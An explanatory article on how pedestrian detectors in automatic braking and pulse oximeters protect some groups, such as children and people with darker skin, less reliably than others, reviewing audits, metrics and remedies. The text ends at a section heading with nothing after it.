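# Unequal Protection from Safety Systems That Recognize Some People Less Reliably

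## How can a safety system protect some people less than others?

Some safety devices can protect a person only after recognizing them or reading a signal from their body. A car with automatic braking must detect a pedestrian before it can brake for them. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger that estimates blood oxygen, must first read light that has passed through the skin. If this step works less well for a subgroup of the population, such as children or people with dark skin, the device protects them less, even though nobody chose this.

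Researchers have scored pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in street images, separately on different groups of pedestrians. Physicians and regulators have compared oximeter readings with blood samples and found that the devices overestimate blood oxygen more often in people with darker skin.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes without the driver's input when a collision is near. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that 20 manufacturers have put AEB on nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Current systems can typically detect pedestrians as well as cars.

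Suppose a camera behind a car's windshield captures a street at dusk as a woman steps off the curb. A detector trained on many labeled images draws rectangular boxes around places where a person may be and gives each box a confidence score, here a number between 0 and 1. The program then keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold, a step described in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018). If the threshold is 0.5, the program keeps a box around a man on the sidewalk that scores 0.9 but discards the box around the woman, which scores 0.4. The software then treats the road ahead as empty.

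If the system had kept her box, it would have calculated her distance and how fast the car was closing on her. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes the next steps in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The car warns the driver, brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Without the box, the car does none of this, so the woman depends on the driver alone, and the car hits her if the driver is looking elsewhere.

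A lower threshold would have kept her box. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that lowering the threshold finds more of the real objects but also lets through more false ones. Here a false alarm is a box where there is no person, and in a car it can mean hard braking on a clear road with a truck close behind. So every manufacturer settles on a threshold that accepts some misses. If the scores for one group of people tend to be lower than everyone else's, the same threshold discards more of their boxes and the system protects them less.

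A car may still detect a person it misses in one image, because its camera takes many frames a second and many cars also check the camera against radar. When NHTSA estimated the cost of its rule, it expected only 5 percent of vehicles to need an extra radar sensor. The gap in braking may therefore be smaller than the gap researchers measure on single images, but it may not be.

### The same chain in a pulse oximeter

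Most pulse oximeters don't use AI, but they are the best documented case of a safety device that manufacturers calibrated and tested on too narrow a population. The steps from signal to protection also match those in the car.

An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger, and a sensor measures how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. According to Lee and Patel's *Pulse Oximeters*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the device converts the ratio of those measurements into a percentage using an algorithm and a lookup table that the manufacturer has built from calibration data. To produce these data, healthy volunteers breathe different levels of oxygen until their oxygen saturation has covered a range from about 75 to 100 percent, while the manufacturer matches the light signal to blood measurements, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*.

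That table serves the same purpose as a detector's training images. In both cases, engineers record how the signal looks in some people, then apply the result to everyone else. The mix of people and conditions in such data is the system's training distribution. It has been easy to leave people out of the data for oximeters. FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024) describes the agency's 2013 advice that accuracy studies include at least ten healthy subjects, and that at least two of them or 15 percent of the group, whichever was larger, have dark skin.

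A pulse oximeter displays SpO2, its estimate of oxygen saturation. Measuring the true value, SaO2, requires a sample of arterial blood. Clinicians use SpO2 to decide who needs treatment first and when to start, increase or withdraw treatment, and some devices automatically compare SpO2 with a threshold. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, includes home monitors for infants with alarms that alert a caregiver when a reading falls outside a preset range.

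If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 87 percent and the monitor's alarm is set at 90, an oximeter reading of 88 sounds the alarm and brings a nurse, but a reading of 92 does not. The second case is occult hypoxemia, low arterial oxygen that the oximeter shows as acceptable. The same five-point error in a patient at 94 percent would probably change nothing. In a 2021 safety notice, the FDA said the inaccuracy may often be too small to matter clinically but warned that low oxygen could go unrecognized.

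### How researchers count misses

The basic measure for a detector is its miss rate, the share of people present whom it fails to detect. False alarms do not affect this rate. If 200 pedestrians appear in a set of images and the detector misses 30 of them, the miss rate is 15 percent.

An evaluator needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as detecting a person. Annotators first draw a true box around each pedestrian by hand. The evaluator then divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union. The prediction counts as a detection if this ratio exceeds the overlap threshold, which is usually 0.5 and sometimes 0.75. For example, if a true box is 100 pixels wide and a predicted box of the same size sits 30 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 70 pixels of width and together span 130, which gives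 a ratio of 0.54. This slightly misplaced box counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75, so miss rates are comparable only when they use the same overlap threshold.

The miss-rate gap is the miss rate of the group in question minus that of the comparison group, in percentage points, so a positive gap means less protection for the group in question. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports average miss rates of 43.89 percent for children and 23.75 percent for adults across eight detectors, a gap of 20.14 points. The paper's table lists this as minus 20.14 because it uses equal opportunity difference, which subtracts detection rates instead of miss rates and so reverses the sign. The children's miss rate is nearly double the adults', so calling it "20 percent higher" could mislead readers.

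The gap in miss rates between two groups can depend on the confidence threshold as well as on the detector. Raising the threshold raises both groups' miss rates, but not necessarily by the same amount. This is a good reason to compute the difference at several thresholds, as Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*.

Many papers report average precision (AP) instead. An evaluator moves the confidence threshold through its whole range and, at each setting, records precision (the share of kept boxes that really contain a person) and recall (the share of people found, or one minus the miss rate). AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. AP50 and AP75 are the AP scores at overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

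AP is useful for ranking detectors but less useful for measuring who gets protection. It combines results across many thresholds, while a car runs at only one, and a detector with a high AP can still perform badly at that threshold. Precision is also hard to split by group, because a false alarm contains no person whose age or skin tone could be recorded. Li and colleagues' annotators labeled only pedestrians who were large enough and mostly unobstructed, so a correct box on an unlabeled pedestrian could be counted as a false alarm. The researchers therefore dropped the one fairness measure that needed a false-alarm count.

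Computer vision researchers have long split scores by type of object. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes separate average precision (AP) scores for small, medium and large objects in COCO, a standard image collection where 41 percent of the objects are small. Scores can be reported separately for groups of people in the same way.

### Three scales for skin tone

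Anyone who wants to compare results by skin tone has to record it somehow, and the common scales measure different things.

The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology and has six types. Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it to describe how skin burns or tans in sunlight, and researchers later adopted it as a color scale. It fits that use loosely, since people in types IV and V both rarely burn. The much newer Monk scale has ten shades from light to dark, and a rater picks the closest match by eye. That is still a judgment, but the FDA cites high agreement between raters, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96.

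The individual typology angle (ITA) takes the human eye out of it. An instrument reads the skin's lightness, $L^*$, and its position between blue and yellow, $b^*$, and a formula turns the two into an angle:

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi} \times \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

Skin with a lightness of 70 and a $b^*$ of 20 has an individual typology angle (ITA) of 45 degrees. If the lightness is 30 and $b^*$ is unchanged, the ITA is minus 45 degrees. A higher ITA means lighter skin. ITA closely tracks the melanin in skin samples, but it varies over the body, and a fingertip has far less melanin than an arm.

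Oximeter researchers can measure a volunteer's skin tone on more than one scale. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, which tested 34 oximeters, recorded both Monk shades and ITA, and the FDA now proposes that manufacturers do the same. Auditors working from street photographs cannot measure skin with an instrument, so they have to label it by eye, often in poor light. Hospital records usually list only race or ethnicity, which the FDA calls an inaccurate proxy for pigmentation.

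### What an average conceals

Here is an invented example. A detector faces 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 98 percent belong to group A and 2 percent to group B.

| | People present | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,800 | 490 | 5% |
| Group B | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 540 | 5.4% |

The overall miss rate of 5.4 percent is close to group A's because it weights each group's rate by the group's share of the people (0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 25). Someone who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect a 20-point gap. Even if the detector missed everyone in group B, the overall rate would be 6.9 percent, which could be mistaken for that of a slightly weaker product.

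The overall miss rate also influences where engineers direct their effort. Lowering group B's miss rate to 5 percent would reduce the overall rate by 0.4 percentage points, while lowering group A's from 5 to 4.5 percent would reduce it by 0.49. A team trying to reduce the overall rate therefore gains more by making the well-protected group slightly safer, and may do so without meaning to neglect group B.

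Oximeter testing has had the same weakness. According to the FDA, the main accuracy figure in premarket studies pools the errors from every measurement on every participant.

### Why the failure is hard to notice

When a car brakes hard for nothing, the driver feels it and may complain to the dealer. A failure to brake for someone is harder to notice because the car behaves exactly as it would without automatic emergency braking (AEB). Vehicle records can also omit these failures. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA sought comment on having cars store data about significant AEB events. In an example from JD Supra, a legal news site, recording starts when the system has cut the car's speed by more than 12 miles per hour, so a failure to brake for a pedestrian would not trigger that recording. Drivers and manufacturers also have an interest in reducing false alarms. In November 2026, NHTSA asked the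 public for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected stops in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The federal standard does test for misses with a pedestrian mannequin, but on a test track rather than in the places where most pedestrians are.

The person put at risk when a safety system misses something often had no say in choosing the system. Pedestrians, for example, have no say in which cars drivers buy. NHTSA observed that pedestrian braking protects "someone other than a vehicle occupant" and doubted that the market would spread it as quickly as braking for other cars. Hospital patients also rarely choose the oximeter used on them, though people who buy one for home use do.

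Each miss also looks like an isolated accident, so the gap shows up only when miss rates are compared across groups. Of the 50 people the detector missed in group B, it would have missed 10 even at group A's miss rate, and no one can tell from a single case whether it is one of those 10 or one of the extra 40. An investigator at the scene finds darkness, a dark coat, and a distracted driver, and all of these may be real causes.

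The FDA's files on oximeters show how little case reports can reveal. Between January 2000 and October 2023, the agency received 12,248 reports of problems with prescription oximeters. FDA staff read the 681 that mentioned skin or reported a death, and found 101 that might involve inaccurate readings. Three of those noted that the patient was African American, and 85 lacked enough information to explain the inaccuracy. An earlier and wider search, which Lee and Patel presented, found 1,398 reports of possible inaccuracy, of which 1,198 lacked enough information to explain it. More detailed reports would have helped, but nobody could have calculated a rate from them, because the files do not record how many patients of any skin tone had worn an oximeter without trouble.

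## Which pedestrians do detection systems miss more often?

Researchers use labeled photographs to measure how often a detector misses people, because accident files cannot show this. The main audits of this kind date from 2019 to 2025. They consistently show that detectors miss children more often than adults, and the largest test of age found a wide gap. One audit also found that detectors miss women somewhat more often than men at night. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than news coverage suggests, because the best-known result, from 2023, disappeared when the researchers revised their paper.

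### Children

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested whether 33 detection methods miss children more often than adults. He expected that they would, because children look small in photographs and run, sit and bend down more than adults.

His images came from the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. He labeled each person himself as child or adult and as male or female. He kept only people who stood close to the camera with little or nothing in front of them, so that distance and obstruction would not distort the comparison. That left 589 people, of whom about 41 (7 percent) were children.

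Of the 33 methods, 27 had a higher miss rate for children than for adults, including all 24 methods with miss rates below 30 percent. On average, children's miss rate was 4 percentage points higher than adults' (1.3 times as high) across all 33 methods and 7 points higher (1.4 times as high) across those 24. The paper prints the gaps as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but these are fractions.

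The most accurate method, PCN, missed children at almost twice the rate it missed adults, but it still detected more children than the second-best method did. A carmaker that rejected PCN for its unequal results could therefore have left children worse off, so Brandão thought PCN might still be the right choice.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 33 were tested on the same 41 or so children. If a few of those children were crouching or half turned away, most of the methods would fail on the same few, and their agreement would tell us little about children in general. His significance test (p = 0.043) treats each method as a separate observation, so it can't rule this out. The photographs also did not come from cars, and the methods are old. His table lists only two of them as deep neural networks, the kind of program that modern detectors use.

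Li and colleagues, whose average figures for children and adults appeared earlier, had far more children in their data. They labeled 20,115 people by age, 591 of them children, in 8,311 images from four collections of driving scenes. Two annotators labeled each image independently, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The researchers tested eight detectors, four for objects of many kinds and four for pedestrians only, and counted a person as missed if no detection box reached an overlap of 0.5 with that person.

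| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 |
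| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

Every detector missed more children than adults in all four collections, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. This is much better evidence than the 2019 result because each collection contains different children.

The table also shows why the gap alone is a poor guide to who gets protected. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it misses half the children, and its gap is small mainly because it misses so many adults too. Cascade R-CNN has a wider gap but misses only about a quarter of the children. It misses about one adult in 20, so its miss rate for children is five times its rate for adults. The better detectors in this test missed fewer children and fewer adults, but the relative improvement was larger for adults.

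An overall miss rate would have hidden all of this. With 19,524 adults and 591 children, the pooled figure is

$$\frac{19{,}524 \times 23.75 + 591 \times 43.89}{20{,}115} \approx 24.3 \text{ percent,}$$

which is about 0.6 points above the rate for adults alone. If the detectors had missed every single child, the pooled rate would have been 26 percent.

Li and colleagues worried that having so few children among so many adults might distort the comparison, so they repeated it with random samples of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the adults. The gap hardly changed, staying between 28.4 and 29.8 points for YOLOX. This was to be expected, because removing adults at random leaves their miss rate about the same. The test shows that the gap doesn't come from the number of adults in the test images, but it can't show what would happen if the detectors had been trained on more children.

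The eight detectors missed 41.25 percent of children by day and 63.20 percent at night, compared with 18.80 and 37.72 percent of adults, so the gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points. The night figures are based on few children, though. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 71, so one more missed child would raise a detector's rate by 1.4 points. The researchers found nearly the same gap in wet and dry weather, but every detector's miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests a sample of only about 20.

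The detectors processed single images, and many of the people in them appeared small, so these results don't mean that a car fails to notice 44 percent of the children in front of it. Li and colleagues found that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the people the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes.

### Women at night

Researchers had less reason to expect a gender gap, because pedestrian detection involves finding a whole body rather than analyzing a face. Brandão included gender mostly as a contrast with earlier audits of face analysis. Of the 33 methods he tested, 24 missed women more often than men, but the average difference was 1 percentage point and not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

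Li and colleagues found the same overall. Their eight detectors missed 21.52 percent of women and 20.32 percent of men, a gap of 1.19 points that chance could explain. By day the detectors missed 17.32 percent of women and 17.24 percent of men, but at night they missed 36.57 percent of women and 33.20 percent of men. All eight missed women more often than men at night, by between 0.17 points (MGAN) and 6.14 points (ALFNet), and the difference was significant for six of them.

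Most of the images show daytime scenes, so the overall figure mostly reflects conditions with no gap. Averaging over lighting conditions can hide a group's risk, just as averaging over people can.

The 3-point gap is small compared with the one for children, and it may be unreliable because annotators judged gender from appearance, which is hard in a dark image. The people they could label at night may be those who stood under a streetlight or close to the car, and they may not be typical. The gap also did not appear in rain, where the detectors missed men slightly more often than women, although that difference was not significant.

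### Skin tone in the 2019 audit

Before a 2023 study made the idea famous, Streetsblog USA (2020) had already reported that automated vehicles may detect darker-skinned pedestrians less often. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), three researchers at Georgia Tech, made the first detailed measurements in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They added skin tone labels to BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

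The researchers sorted pedestrians into two groups, Fitzpatrick skin types I to III (lighter) and IV to VI (darker). When they tried this on a random sample of all the pedestrians, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers about the same person, mainly because many of the cropped pictures were tiny. They therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, the area of a 100-by-100-pixel square.

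For the training images, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers judged whether the person in each box had lighter or darker skin, and could also answer that the skin color was unclear or that the box held no person. Where at least two agreed on lighter or darker, the researchers used that label, which gave them 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The researchers labeled the validation images, set aside for testing, themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned people made up 22 percent of those labeled in the training images and 20.5 percent in the validation images, and this similarity is mildly reassuring about the workers' labels.

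The researchers then tested eight models, four versions each of two well-known designs, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. All eight were trained on COCO, the general image collection, rather than BDD100K. The researchers repeated the test without partly hidden people to see whether obstruction could explain a difference. To check whether time of day could, they ran one model, this time trained on BDD100K, on day and night images separately.

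| People tested | AP50, lighter | AP50, darker | AP75, lighter | AP75, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, average of eight models | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Unobstructed only, average of eight models | 94.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Daytime, one model | 91.8% | 91.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Night, one model | 81.4% | 91.7% | 41.7% | 53.2% |

The result depends almost entirely on how closely a box must fit a person to count as a detection. At the strict overlap threshold of 0.75, all eight models scored higher on lighter-skinned people, by 6.3 to 16.4 points. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the average difference was 0.6 points, and two models scored slightly higher on darker-skinned people. So the models found the two groups about equally well, but the boxes around darker-skinned people fitted less closely. The paper's introduction describes "uniformly poorer performance" on darker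 skin, which is true at the 0.75 threshold but not at 0.5.

A loose box is much less dangerous than no box, since the car still detects that someone is there. But it may still matter, because a car that uses the box's position to estimate a pedestrian's distance and direction will be less accurate when the box is in the wrong place.

Part of the AP75 gap may also come from how people drew the boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that BDD100K annotators often included a person's umbrella or suitcase in the box, while COCO generally leaves such things out. A model trained on COCO would box only the body and fall short of a 0.75 overlap, even though it had found the person. If darker-skinned people in these images carried bags more often, the model would score lower on them for that reason. The researchers trained only one model design on both datasets, and its AP75 gap was 9.5 points after training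 on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. The smaller gap with BDD100K fits this explanation, but because a gap remained, the boxes probably account for only part of it.

The two checks did not explain the gap either. Excluding partly hidden people widened it slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. In daytime images, it was about as large as for the same model across all images. At night it reversed, and the model did better on darker-skinned people by 11.5 points, but that sample included only 69 lighter-skinned and 15 darker-skinned people. Detecting or missing one of those 15 people changes their detection rate by almost 7 points, so the reversal on its own proves nothing, as Wilson and colleagues caution.

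The main comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers tested all eight models on the same 100 darker-skinned people, which they calculated was too few to be confident about a gap of this size. They also found that giving darker-skinned people more weight in training narrowed part of the difference.

### The gap that disappeared

The first version of Li and colleagues' audit, released in August 2023, reported detection gaps of 7.52 points by skin tone and 19.67 points by age. *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a news article from King's College London, where one team member worked, described detection as "just over 7.5% more accurate" for light-skinned pedestrians. It added that the bias against dark-skinned people grew in low light and low contrast, and that a major cause was the larger number of light-skinned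 people in the training images.

Two days later, the claim was in the headline of The Next Web's *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023). Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* gave the exact figures. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, included the study in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), lists physical injury and death among the types of harm, although the researchers had only tested software on photographs.

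Later versions of the paper, including the one published in a software engineering journal in 2025, no longer show this gap. The eight detectors missed 29.71 percent of darker-skinned people and 30.15 percent of lighter-skinned people, a difference that is not significant. The claim about darkness also reversed, as the detectors missed 44.01 percent of darker-skinned people and 47.17 percent of lighter-skinned people at night. In the images with the lowest contrast, the two rates were almost equal, at 44.02 and 44.75 percent.

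It is unclear what went wrong the first time. The later versions report the new numbers without mentioning the old figure in either the discussion of skin tone or the list of threats to the study's validity. The age gap barely changed between versions, from 19.67 to 20.14 points. Replacing the detectors or changing the rule for a miss would probably have changed the age gap too, so the researchers more likely changed how they labeled or scored skin tone, but this is a guess. The King's College London announcement has no note about the revision.

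The new average also combines two opposite patterns. The four general detectors missed 6.2 percent of lighter-skinned people on average and 3.6 percent of darker-skinned people. The difference was statistically significant for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which all missed lighter-skinned people more often. The four pedestrian detectors showed a slight difference in the other direction, missing 54.1 percent of lighter-skinned and 55.8 percent of darker-skinned people. These results don't show that cars endanger people with light skin, but the three significant differences are evidence against a general failure to detect people with dark skin.

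The pedestrian detectors also missed more than half of the people in one set, even though all of these people were fairly large in the image. This suggests that the detectors worked poorly on this particular collection, so their results are weak evidence of how skin tone affects a detector that works properly.

That collection was again BDD100K, and Li and colleagues reused the skin tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had gathered from Mechanical Turk. Their total of 3,513 labels matches the number in the 2019 training set, and their percentages fit the same split of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. For instance, YOLOX missed 3.80 percent of darker-skinned people, or 30 out of 789.

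The later study is a larger test than the earlier one, because it includes 789 darker-skinned people, while the 2019 AP scores are based on the 100 in the validation images. It also had more people at night (119, judging by the percentages) and still found no sign that darkness makes detectors miss darker-skinned people more. But the two studies are not independent, because both use the same image collection from two American metropolitan areas and the same division of people into lighter- and darker-skinned. Both also include only people large enough in the image for an annotator to judge their skin, so neither can show how well detectors recognize darker-skinned people who are far away, where detection is hardest.

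Within those limits, the two audits agree. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the gap was 0.6 points of average precision for the 2019 models and 0.44 points of miss rate for the later detectors. Researchers who conclude that the 2019 paper found bias and the later one denied it are mostly comparing results at different overlap thresholds.

The claim still appears in research papers. In the introduction to a 2025 paper, Khoshkdahan and colleagues state that detectors have a higher miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians and cite the 2019 audit, although it reported average precision (AP). They also cite it as finding 2.8 percent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point difference in the audit, between AP scores of 54.6 and 51.8, covers day and night images together. In the night images alone, darker-skinned people had the higher score.

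*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested pedestrian detection in simulated scenes, where researchers can control the weather, the distance and who is present. It reports that skin tone and body size affected detection, depending on how many people of each group the scene contained. Simulation avoids the shortage of labeled images of people, but a detector may respond differently to a computer-drawn pedestrian than to a real one.

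Face detection seems to differ from pedestrian detection. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds ethnicity and sex labels to a standard collection of face images, cites four earlier studies in which face detectors tended to work less well for dark-skinned people. The difference may be because clothing covers most of a pedestrian but little of a face, but either way, results about faces are not evidence about pedestrians.

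### Posture and direction

People also differ in how they stand and which way they face, and the samples for these traits are far larger. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used data on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The collection already recorded the position of 17 joints on each body and the direction each person faced, so nobody had to judge these people by eye for the audit. A program used the joints to determine whether each person's legs were straight and together, as in standing, or apart or bent, as in walking.

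The researchers tested eight detectors, including three variants of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47 percent of all pedestrians on average. The table shows how much higher the miss rate was for the first group in each pair.

| Pedestrians compared | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
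| Arms straight, against an elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, against seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side, against seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden, against visible | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, against visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, against visible | 4.7 |

The side view matters most for safety because a person the camera sees from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car. Hidden legs are also common, such as when someone steps out from behind a parked car and only their head and chest are visible.

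With almost 200,000 people, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's h, which measures how far apart two proportions are, regardless of sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The average values for posture and direction are between 0.07 and 0.16, so these effects are real but modest. Hiding a knee or an ankle has a much larger effect, with a value of about 0.55.

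These gaps widened as the confidence threshold rose. CSP missed people seen from the side 5.8 points more often than people seen from behind when it kept every box, and 13.6 points more often when it kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.75. For the larger general version of YOLOv12, the gap in miss rates between standing and walking people grew from 4.6 to 15.7 points over the same range. A manufacturer that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms may therefore widen these gaps without noticing.

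The gaps were smaller with a more accurate detector, Cascade R-CNN, which missed 5.63 percent of all pedestrians at the 0.25 threshold and had a gap of 2.5 percentage points between side and back views. Distance does not seem to explain the pattern, because every difference stayed in the same direction when the researchers left out people who appeared less than about 110 pixels tall.

Everyone is seen from the side at times, so a gap by viewing angle is not unequal protection in the same sense as a gap between children and adults. But if children spend more time in postures that detectors handle badly, posture would account for part of their higher miss rate, as Brandão suspected. None of these audits can test this, because none has age and posture labels for the same people.

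### Groups without a miss rate

Wheelchair users are an obvious group to test because they sit lower than most adults and a chair changes their outline, but none of these audits gives a miss rate for them. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), an American advocacy group, has pressed the US Department of Transportation for assurance that vehicle software recognizes disabled people outside the car. DREDF's *A wheelchair user crossed the street* mentions modeling and anecdotes in which automated vehicles sped up instead of stopping when they encountered a wheelchair user, and notes that training images often leave out wheelchair users. These are good reasons to test detectors, but they do not show how often detectors miss wheelchair users or how that rate compares with the rate for other adults.

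The posture results come from a study that didn't look at wheelchairs, and they don't establish whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often. Detectors did worse when a person's knees and ankles were hidden, which might apply to some wheelchair users, but better when a person's knees were bent, which applies to most.

Older people are missing from the results for a different reason. The audits by Brandão and by Li and colleagues use only two age groups, so an 80-year-old is counted as an adult along with a 25-year-old. If detectors miss older people more often, the combined adult miss rate of 23.75 percent doesn't show it. Li and colleagues explain that annotators cannot reliably recognize disability or old age in images from a car's camera, which is a fair reason not to guess. A team could instead photograph volunteers who state their own age and disability, though this would cost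 more than labeling existing pictures.

Evidence on newer detectors is similarly incomplete. The YOLOv12 models are the most recent in any of these audits, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test them by age, gender or skin tone. The figures for children come from detectors available by 2023. Later detectors probably miss fewer children, but the 2023 results give no reason to expect them to miss children and adults at equal rates. In those results, the two detectors that missed the fewest adults had the highest ratio of child to adult miss rates.

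## Why do a system's errors fall on some groups, and what reduces them?

Wilson and colleagues argue that "biased data", which people often blame for unequal errors, lumps together several problems, such as who appears in the data, how well the data capture what matters, and which errors count most during training. A fix for one problem may do nothing for another. For example, if a detector misses children because they cover too few pixels, giving each child more weight during training will not increase the number of pixels.

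At least six causes can produce a gap, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | How to check for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Compare the group's error on training images with its error on new ones | Collect more examples of the group |
| A training loss that averages over everyone | Raise the group's weight and see whether its error falls | Reweighting, or minimizing the worst group's loss |
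| A weaker signal | Compare people who match in size, lighting and obstruction | A sharper camera or larger input images |
| A shortcut that holds only in the majority | Test on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Examples that break the shortcut, or minimizing the worst group's loss |
| One threshold for groups whose scores differ | Measure the gap at several thresholds | Separate thresholds |
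| Inconsistent labels | Ask experts to relabel a sample from each group | Corrected labels and clearer labeling rules |

### Too few examples, or too little weight

A detector learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Usually this is the average over all training examples. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $N$ examples, an average loss of $L_g$ and a weight of $w_g$, the total is

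$$L = \sum_g w_g \, \frac{n_g}{N} \, L_g$$

Ordinary training gives each person's loss a weight of 1, so each group influences the result in proportion to its size. In the BDD100K training images, lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 2,724 to 789, or about 3.5 to 1. Suppose a change to the model would lower the loss by 0.1 for each lighter-skinned person and raise it by 0.3 for each darker-skinned person. The summed loss would fall by 272 for lighter-skinned people and rise by 237 for darker-skinned people. Because the total would fall, training would push the model toward the change, even though it harms each darker-skinned person three times as much as it helps each lighter-skinned person. If each darker-skinned person's loss had a weight of 3.5, the increase of 237 would count as 828, the total would rise, and training would push the model away from the change.

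Wilson and colleagues tested this repair on Faster R-CNN. They trained it on BDD100K ten times at each of five weights for darker-skinned people, keeping the weight for everyone else at 1. The scores are AP75, which requires a box to fit a person closely.

| Weight on darker-skinned people | AP75, lighter | AP75, darker | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 |
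| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight of the darker-skinned group's examples improved the scores for both groups, but about four fifths of the gap remained. That weight should nearly equalize the two groups' influence on the loss, since 3 × 789 is 2,367, against 2,724 for the larger group. (This follows the paper's appendix, which weights individual examples. The formula in its main text divides each group's loss by the group's size, which would make their influence equal even without the extra weight.) The larger group's greater influence therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, and even that part is uncertain, because the darker-skinned group's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.3 points.

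Lighter-skinned people benefited too, which is odd if the two groups were competing for influence. The extra weight may have taught the detector more about large, clearly visible pedestrians of any skin tone, and less about cars and background. Tripling the weight on both groups would have tested this, but the researchers did not try it.

Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of variety. Training images of 50 children show few of the ways children stand, run and dress, however heavily each child is weighted. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule of thumb that the gap between a group's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. By that rule, the gap would be about 1.9 times as large for 789 people as for 2,724, and halving it would take four times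 as many people.

A group's size in the data does not always explain how often detectors miss its members, though. In the data Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, about three quarters of pedestrians had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than pedestrians with a bent elbow.

Dividing people into two groups also hides differences within each group. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) treats skin tone as a continuous range and weights the training images according to how well they cover each part of it. In most cases, this weakened the link between a tone's rarity and the classifier's accuracy more than weighting by category did. Weighting by category sometimes reduced the gaps between groups but made results less fair for individuals.

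### Shortcuts and the worst group's loss

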